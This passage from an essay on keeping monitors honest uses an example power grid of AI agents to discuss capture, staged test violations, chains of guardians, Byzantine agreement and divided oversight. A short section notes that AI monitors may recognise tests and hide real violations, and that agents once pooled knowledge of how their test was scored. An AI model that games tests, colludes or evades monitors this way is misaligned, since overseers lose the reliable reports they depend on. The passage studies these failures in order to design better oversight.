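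The regulator can also lower the reward needed to prevent silence by reducing $k$ or $G$. Banning the monitor's staff from taking jobs at the companies might cut $k$ to 0.3, and a reward above 30 would then be enough. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, concluded that the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. On the grid, a cap on the profit A can make from its weather sensors would lower $G$, and so the required reward, even if the monitor's staff were no more honest.

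In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group has more power if it benefits from keeping the principal uninformed, so they also disagreed with the idea that regulation simply goes to the highest bidder. This helps A, because a monitor that can hide evidence has something to offer A. B and C want the evidence published, but the regulator already rewards the monitor for reporting it, so any inducement from them would duplicate that reward.

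The figure of 60 depends on how long the gain lasts. If A's dominance were worth 100 a year for ten years, the reward would have to exceed 600, ignoring interest. The share that gets through may also change, because *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) finds that the losses in such deals depend on how much is at stake.

A might use threats as well as payments. If it could inflict a loss of 30 on a monitor that reported it, the reward would have to exceed 90. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) found in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* that a principal who responds closely to a monitor's messages makes retaliation easier. If the regulator investigates A only after a report, A knows that somebody reported it. Occasional investigations without a report would make A less sure of this and give some cover to whoever did report it.

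If the monitor can invent evidence, a large reward, such as 61 for each finding of dominance, would give it an incentive to report dominance every month or to threaten B with a false accusation. Tirole's assumption that evidence can't be forged is reasonable for an ownership record that anyone can check. It is much less reasonable for a claim that A's agent behaved suspiciously on 400 evenings, which somebody else would have to verify.

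### The regress of guardians

Whoever verifies the monitor's findings also needs watching. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband had hired to watch his wife, and adding a second set of guards only repeats the problem. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, addresses this question. Hurwicz shared the prize for work on mechanism design, which studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result.

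He distinguished the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which includes the illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. Under the market rules, A can only make offers, but in the true game it can also bribe the monitor. The reward above 60 is meant to make bribery unattractive.

Hurwicz thought the regress could stop in several ways. Some rules need no guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of a driver who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and have enough power or prestige to discipline others. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt police, and the police guard the voters in turn. Self-interest can also help. In one agency, staff shared their bribes with their supervisors until higher officials organised a sting that advanced their own careers.

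Hurwicz also suggested a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This needs no fourth guard, but he said it works if watching someone succeeds in making them truthful, which is the hard part. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that such a circle is open to collusion, since each guard has indirect control over their own watcher.

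In Strulovici's model, monitors form a chain. The first investigates a possible crime, the second investigates the first one's accusation, and so on. Investigating takes effort and sometimes fails. Monitors earn a reward for exposing the one before them, but they can also offer to hide what they found in return for payment.

If the chain of monitors ends, nobody checks the last one, so it has no reason to investigate before answering. The monitor before it knows that the last monitor's answer will not depend on the truth, so an honest investigation would be wasted effort. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first.

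An endless chain of monitors doesn't help unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. For example, suppose an investigation costs 1, finds existing wrongdoing half the time, and earns at most 100. To keep everyone honest, each reward would eventually have to be at least 0.5 per cent larger than the one before, so after enough steps the rewards would exceed 100.

Real officials don't reason a thousand steps ahead, and the result assumes that every monitor is selfish and every neighbouring pair can make a deal. One reliable intervenor would break the chain of reasoning. But the result is a good argument against relying only on layers of monitors to prevent capture.

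### Violations that somebody ordered

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes testing the monitor with violations that the principal has secretly requested. In the opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would lead him to report one without looking, and a fixed wage would let him skip the check. Ann therefore takes some money from the till herself some nights without telling him. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

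The same idea works when a monitor watches a worker. In Rahman's main example, a principal usually asks the worker, Friday, to work, but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. Robinson, the monitor, earns money only if his report matches the request. Suppose Friday gets the request to work 90 per cent of the time. A correct report of work then pays Robinson $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, and a correct report of shirking pays $1/0.1$, or 10. If he checks every time, he earns on average

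$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{0.1} = 2$$

If he always gives the same answer without checking, he earns 1 on average and saves effort worth 1. Checking and not checking are then equally good for him, so a slightly higher payment makes checking better.

Organisations already use such tests. US airport security shows inspectors images of bombs on their screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On the grid, the regulator could secretly ask C to make a series of offers that looked like market manipulation, compensate it for any loss, and see whether the monitor reported the offers.

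Rahman answers the regress by arguing that nobody has to prevent every deviation by the monitor. The principal can penalise any deviation that changes the pattern of reports, and if a deviation never changes that pattern, the principal can still learn from the reports what the workers did. This argument is convincing about the reports, but the tests would not detect a monitor that reported accurately and also sold B's trading plans to A.

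The contract depends on several other conditions:

- The principal keeps its promises and has not itself been captured.
- The worker doesn't tell the monitor which violations are tests. Rahman acknowledges that Robinson could buy this information from Friday.
- The principal can make large payments. If only one request in a thousand is to shirk, catching it must pay about 1,000.
- The monitor can't tell a requested violation from a real one.

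The last condition matters because Robinson earns nothing for reporting shirking that nobody requested. His report then doesn't match the request to work. He still reports the shirking if he thinks it is a test, but if he recognises it as real, he earns more by reporting that Friday worked. A regulator that copied the contract exactly could end up rewarding the monitor for catching staged manipulation by C and for concealing a real takeover by A. It would need to add a separate reward for reporting real violations, backed by evidence.

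### When the monitor is an AI agent

A monitor of AI agents would probably use AI too, because people can't read millions of messages a day. The prospect of a job at Company A could still influence the engineers who choose the thresholds and the executives who sign the contracts, even though it couldn't influence the software.

Large payments are also less of an obstacle, because developers can reward accurate reports during training without paying wages. They can test a copy of the monitor on thousands of staged violations overnight, more than any restaurant owner could stage to test Bob.

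The conditions about secrecy are harder to meet. Developers have found that language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and a monitor that did so could report every staged violation and still miss the real ones. The results also apply only to the version tested. If A supplies the monitor's underlying model, A could change the monitor's behaviour after the test.

Collusion might be easier as well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled what they learned about how their test was scored, the kind of sharing Rahman's contract has to prevent. They were not monitors, so the case is only weak evidence about what monitors would do.

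Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. An AI monitor fast enough to follow such agents would be another agent of the same kind. The regulator would have trouble seeing why the monitor had cleared A, and the monitor might be fooled by the same misleading message as the agents it watched.

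### Strength against capture and power over others

The possibility of capture seems to create a dilemma. A weak monitor would be easy for the watched component to capture, but one strong enough to resist capture might itself dominate the grid.

The argument uses "strong" to mean both hard to capture and able to intervene against others. A monitor is harder to capture if it has things like secure funding, separate sensors, a model that no watched company supplies, and rewards larger than any side payment. A weather institute with its own instruments and a guaranteed budget could be very hard to capture, yet have no power to stop anyone from trading. A could easily capture an operator that can disconnect any company if the operator's managers all expected to work for A one day.

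Giving the monitor more power can make capture more likely. Suppose the monitor can suspend agents as well as report on them. A still gains 100 if the monitor hides A's dominance, but it could gain another 200 if the monitor suspended B on a pretext. The total gain rises to 300, so the monitor's reward for honesty must exceed 180 instead of 60. If A did capture this monitor, B and C would be worse off than with no monitor, because A could have them suspended.

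The dilemma is less strict than it looks because the regulator can give a monitor secure funding and its own sensors without letting it disconnect anyone.

However, the two kinds of strength overlap. A monitor that can't demand records depends on A to provide them voluntarily, so it needs some power over A to be independent of A. If A is very large, the monitor may also need so many sensors and computers that the other companies start to depend on it.

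Accountability creates the most difficult overlap. A monitor that nobody can dismiss or overrule is safe from pressure by A, but B, C and the courts can't correct it either. If the companies can dismiss it by a majority of their 100 votes, A, which has 50, needs only one more to remove a monitor that has begun to investigate it. Giving the decision to a court or a parliament would prevent A from controlling it directly, but would give A a reason to try to influence that body.

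## Designs that divide the monitoring among several parties

A divided design gives the powers to observe, judge and intervene to different parties. On the example grid, a records office could observe, a tribunal could judge, and the operator could intervene, but only after a verdict. Company A gains less from influencing a court or parliament that can't collect evidence or disconnect anyone itself.

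This arrangement protects Company B better than it restrains A. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of the three bodies, independently of the others. If they check one another's work, A needs all three to get B suspended on a pretext, and its chance is 1 in 1,000. To escape a justified suspension, A needs only one, since missing records, a lenient verdict or an operator that never acts would each be enough. The chance that it captures at least one is

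$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

or about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if a single monitor held all three powers. A design that separates the powers therefore also needs more than one party for each job, so that one captured party can't stop the process.

### Separate branches for agent economies

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) applies the separation of powers to economies of AI agents. A "logic monopoly" exists when one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result. Current software for teams of agents assigns these roles through written instructions, and nothing stops an agent from ignoring them. Ruan would have one branch write the rules for each task as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. A second branch would do the work within those rules, and a third would check the results before release.

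Ruan also borrows an idea from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argued that modern constitutions need an "integrity branch" of bodies, such as auditors-general and electoral commissions, that watch the other branches without governing. In Ruan's design, a public blockchain does part of this job by keeping a record that outsiders can check. The design uses the blockchain and token of the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. Ruan concedes, however, that a single company could manage with an ordinary database and that a group of companies that know each other might not need a blockchain either. The companies in the example grid know each other, so they might not need one.

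In the follow-up, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), "logic monopoly" means the opacity of a whole society of agents rather than the power of a single agent. Agents vote on the rules, software carries them out, and a panel of at least five people hears disputes. Panel members may not have ties to any agent in the economy, and a two-thirds vote can take away a member's deposit. Each agent has a human owner who pays for its violations.

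The panel doesn't keep the records it relies on, so record-keeping is separate from judging. But the panel can also freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution, so it both judges and intervenes. Ruan and Zhang calculate that a bribe large enough to sway it would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the task at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That is true only if the briber gains less than the bribe costs. If the panel overlooked Company A's dominance for years, the company might gain far more than any one task is worth.

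A rule based on the Herfindahl index is meant to keep any agent from winning more than about 63 per cent of the work. A company posing as several agents could escape the limit unless someone calculated the shares by owner.

Most of this has not been built. Ruan's detailed case study of a cross-border payment is imagined, including the corrupted sanctions list that the system detects in 11 seconds, and its 81 per cent saving in time is a target. Ruan and Zhang published 23 hypotheses in advance for a simulated economy of 200 agents, but their April 2026 paper reports only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The pilot suggests that the simulation can run but provides no evidence that the division prevents abuse.

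The planned experiment would also leave important questions open. Its collusion test has five agents submit identical voting rankings, which is the easiest kind of collusion to detect. The design also assumes that four administrative agents are trustworthy, including the one that briefs voters on the evidence, but a company that wanted to control the system would probably target these agents first.

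### Why three monitors cannot tolerate one liar

If several monitors do the same job, they need a way to agree on a decision even if one of them sends false reports. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982). In their scenario, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. *SafeMPI*, a paper on errors in computer clusters, restates the two requirements: all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

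Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that without signed messages, a group needs at least $3f + 1$ members to tolerate $f$ faulty ones. It therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one that sends false messages, and seven to tolerate two.

An example with three monitors shows why. Monitor 1 examines Company A and sends its verdict, "suspend" or "clear", to monitors 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they received. Suppose monitor 2 receives "suspend", but monitor 3 claims to have received "clear". Either monitor 3 is lying about an honest verdict, or monitor 1 sent two different ones. If monitor 3 is lying, monitor 2 has to follow monitor 1 and suspend A. But monitor 2 would see the same messages if monitor 1 were the liar, so it has to suspend A in that case too.

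Suppose that monitor 1 did send conflicting verdicts. Monitor 3 received "clear", but monitor 2 reports that the verdict was "suspend". By the same reasoning, monitor 3 must follow the verdict it received and clear A. The two honest monitors then take opposite actions, and exchanging more unsigned messages cannot fix this.

A fourth monitor solves the problem. Monitors 2, 3 and 4 each take the majority of three verdicts: the one they received from monitor 1 and the two that the others report receiving. If one of monitors 2, 3 and 4 lies, the other two still each have a majority of true reports. If monitor 1 lies, the three honest monitors compare the same verdicts and reach the same result.

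*Supersinglets* explains how the argument extends to larger groups. If six generals could tolerate two traitors, three generals could each play the part of two and tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of work by the computer scientist Nancy Lynch and her collaborators, reports the same limit for keeping clocks in agreement. This limit matters when a monitor compares several companies' logs, because it has to establish which event came first.

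Digital signatures make lying harder, because monitor 3 could no longer invent a "clear" from monitor 1, and monitor 1 could be caught if it signed two contradictory verdicts. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2021), in *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting*, note that with signatures and reliable delivery, a group can tolerate any number of faulty members. However, if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, the group again needs at least $3f + 1$ members to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, because a captured monitor that stays silent then looks like an honest one with a bad connection.

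Monitors can all agree and still be wrong. If A supplies the weather data to all four, they may all reach the same false finding.

### Four monitors with one weakness

Four monitors can tolerate one captured member but not two. If A has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each, independently, the chance that it captures two or more is

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.052$$

This is about half the risk of relying on one monitor. If all four fall together, the risk is still 10 per cent. Larger groups show the same contrast:

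| Monitors | Captured members tolerated | Chance of too many, if independent | Chance if all fall together | Messages per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10% | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% | 3,609 |

The last column counts messages in the original unsigned method. Later methods need far fewer, and *Reaching Efficient Byzantine Agreements in Bipartite Networks* (2022) describes decades of work on reducing the number.

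Real groups of monitors usually fall between the two extremes. Suppose half of each monitor's 10 per cent risk comes from a cause they all share, such as one supplier. The chance of losing at least two of four monitors is then about 6.5 per cent, and adding monitors cannot bring it below 5 per cent. Removing the shared cause would help more than adding a fifth monitor.

Monitors are likely to fail together when they share a model, a data source or an owner. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if all the agents that check a result run on the same language model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and the extra checks lose most of their value. Four monitoring firms may all buy their model from the same supplier, so the operator would have to ask about suppliers before counting the firms as independent.

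Adding independent monitors makes the verdict safer, but it also makes leaks more likely if every monitor holds a full copy of the data. With four monitors, A needs to capture only one to read B's trading plans, and its chance of doing so is 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent with a single monitor.

### The price of three silences

Dividing the work also changes the price of a bribe. In the earlier example, A gained 100 from silence, only 60 per cent of a side payment reached the monitor, and a single monitor needed a reward above 60 to stay honest. Now suppose three monitors each hold proof of A's dominance, and any of them can expose it. A has to silence all three. If the reward for reporting is $R$, each bribe must be at least $R/0.6$, so bribery stops paying when

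$$3 \times \frac{R}{0.6} > 100$$

The reward each monitor needs therefore falls from 60 to 20. Rewarding all three still costs the regulator about 60 in total, but it can save money by paying only the first to report.

That saving disappears if the monitors collude. With a reward of 21 for the first report, the three together give up only 21 by staying silent. A could persuade them by paying slightly more than 35 in total, of which they would receive slightly more than 21, and keep almost 65. The regulator would have to raise the reward for the first report above 60 again or find a way to break up the agreement.

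*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects methods that could help against collusion. One is leniency, in which the first conspirator to confess escapes punishment. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. If the three monitors colluded under a similar rule, each would run the risk that another might confess first.

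Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating monitors so that they don't form lasting partnerships, and using models from different developers so that they don't settle on the same strategy. The team that improves an agent's performance should not decide what counts as collusion. The paper is mainly a survey of ideas, and the experiments it cites involve pricing agents, not monitors. In one simulation, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion.

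Each method has limits:

- Agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward, or make false accusations that are expensive to check.
- An agent that has learned to collude without representing it as collusion has nothing to confess.
- Punishment means little to an agent whose owner can change it slightly and register it again under a new name.
- Restricting communication makes collusion harder, but can also make it harder to report.

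Monitors have to exchange messages to agree on a verdict, and they could use those messages to collude. To make this harder, each monitor could submit a sealed finding before seeing the others'. They could still make a deal beforehand, but a monitor could break it and report the truth before the others could react.

### Public logs of website certificates

Certificate Transparency is an example of divided monitoring at the scale of the internet. A web browser uses a certificate to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates, and a careless or dishonest authority can enable an attacker to impersonate almost any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued a false certificate for Google that somebody used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

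Google engineers designed a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to logs run by different organisations and receives signed receipts. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate without enough receipts, so an attacker has to publish a false certificate in the logs to get it accepted. Site owners can then search the logs for certificates issued in their site's name.

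The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. A log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because $2^{30}$ is roughly a billion. In 2021 a single corrupted bit made one of DigiCert's logs fail such a check, and the company had to stop adding certificates to it.

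The design gives log operators very little power, since they can't revoke a certificate or block a website. Other parties judge what the logs show and decide whether to intervene. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission. After further problems, Google removed Symantec's certificates from the list that Chrome trusts. But this also shows that power has moved to the few browser makers that decide which authorities and logs to trust, and Google runs logs as well as the most popular browser.

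A public record also helps only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address used by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare offers a service that watches such logs, but the company didn't learn of them until September 2025. An operator could also show different versions of its log to different people. Those people would discover this only by comparing what they had seen, and no system for doing so is in general use.

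The grid could use such a log to record who owns each sensor feed and who can edit the register. If agents refused to trade on data from a feed without a current entry, A couldn't secretly use its purchase of the weather sensors. The log would suit offers and private messages less well because publishing them would reveal the companies' strategies. It could hold their fingerprints instead, so that a company couldn't alter its records unnoticed before handing them over.

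### Sensors that leave the verdict to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive traces in the air. A data centre in Vienna sends the raw measurements and its own analyses to member states, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about an event to them. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

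The Vienna centre would find it hard to deceive its members, because a government that distrusts the analysts can have its own experts study the raw data and compare them with readings from its own seismometers. The centre also makes no accusations. These two features are probably one reason rival states accept sensors on their territory.

Host countries operate the stations, however, and can interrupt the data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian weapons testing site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia said that sending it was voluntary. The other members lost those measurements, but they could all see which stations had stopped transmitting and when.

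The network can miss very small explosions. In 2019 a senior US intelligence official said that Russia was probably carrying out tests the treaty forbids. Russia denied it, and the sensor data couldn't settle the matter. The treaty allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of those ratifications were missing after Russia withdrew its own in 2023, so the power to inspect suspicious sites is not yet in effect.

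The separation works best when many parties can analyse the same data. B and C could hire their own meteorologists to examine raw readings from A's sensors. They would have more trouble checking millions of messages between AI agents, especially if only A could afford the computers to analyse them.

### Helbing, Brin and Goertzel on decentralisation

Some writers would go further and have the people being monitored do the monitoring. Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems with computer models at ETH Zurich, argues that the complexity of a networked society grows faster than the computing power available to control it, so a central controller falls further behind. His team developed Nervousnet, a platform for sharing readings from smartphone sensors. Users chose which sensors to turn on and whether their data left the phone.

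On the grid, such a platform could provide a second source of weather data. Differences in air pressure drive the wind, and many phones contain barometers, so thousands of households could help B and C check A's readings. But Nervousnet remained a research project, and it doesn't show that enough people would take part for years. Each volunteer gives up some privacy and battery power, while everyone benefits from the data. An attacker could also register many fake phones.

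The physicist and novelist David Brin begins *The Transparent Society* (1998) with two cities full of cameras. The pictures go to the police in one city, while any citizen of the other can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city because the powerful are accountable there too. In a 2023 *Wired* article, he applied the idea to AI, proposing that AI systems have registered identities and compete to expose one another's misconduct. He compared this to hiring your own lawyer when someone else's lawyer attacks you.

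Brin's proposal gives monitors a motive to work hard without requiring one of them to be more capable than all the others. However, it works only if rivals are strong enough to act on what they see. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that equal access to information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands your papers, seeing the officer's papers in return doesn't make you equally powerful. Similarly, B might learn everything about A's sensors and still have nowhere else to buy weather data.

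Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny in 2011, now favours an AI that runs across many computers with no single owner. Someone could copy part of such a system and give the copy harmful goals. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes dividing the component that guides the system's reasoning into encrypted pieces held by different computers, which would calculate each next step together without any of them seeing the whole. Riskier tasks would require the consent of a larger and more varied group.

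The same method could make leaks from the four monitors less likely. Suppose each monitor holds one piece of B's records, and reading them requires any three pieces. A would then have to capture three monitors instead of one, and its chance of reading the records would fall from 34 per cent to less than half a per cent, again assuming independence. But two captured monitors could block an investigation by withholding their pieces, and the chance of that is still 5.2 per cent.

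Goertzel's proposal is an untested design with draft mathematics. Encryption takes a lot of computation, so he would apply it only to a small, especially important part of the AI's reasoning. He concedes that an authorised group could still use the system for harm, that an attacker could create a group from false identities, and that the protection would be incomplete while the network was new. The design also depends on what he calls "working decentralized human governance", which it can't supply by itself.

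### Delay, expense and missing authority

A serious objection to all of these designs is that they are slow. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that even with signed messages, a method that tolerates $f$ faulty members needs $f + 1$ rounds of communication. That might take a fraction of a second between computers, but days if people have to deliberate. Ruan's imagined dispute panel has 72 hours, but a grid can fail in less than a minute.

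The operator could keep the power to disconnect a plant immediately, as long as the order expired after a day unless two other bodies renewed it. A captured operator could still harm B for a day, perhaps when prices were highest, so B would also need a right to compensation. Questions about who may own the weather sensors can wait for the slower process.

The cost is harder to avoid because independence requires separate sensors, staff and models. Ruan and Zhang estimate that under their default settings, the governance fund would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees to keep it solvent. A body with many members can also be poorly run. The securities firms made this complaint about the exchanges' joint control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, but the exchanges co-owned a single database, which doesn't provide the independent checks that separate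 monitors would.

Monitors may also do less work when they expect others to do it. If each of four monitors skips half its checks at random, all four miss 1 violation in 16, which is worse than a single careful monitor that misses 1 in 20. Giving each monitor some cases that no one else checks would make it harder to rely on the others, but would leave only one monitor to catch violations in those cases.

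Someone also has to choose the monitors, pay them and enforce their verdicts. Browser makers do much of this for Certificate Transparency, and the test-ban treaty depends on governments that can refuse to join. In AgentCity, the human founders write the rules that agents can't change, so the founders have authority before the three branches begin to check one another.

On the example grid, the market rules could settle these questions in advance. Reid and colleagues expect governance in open environments to be polycentric, meaning that it comes from several overlapping centres. A marketplace might exclude agents without a logged identity, and a payment network might refuse to serve them. Each could enforce such a rule on its own users without a world authority, but A could move its agents to a marketplace with looser requirements. The rule would restrain A only if all the marketplaces and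 payment networks that A needed most adopted it.
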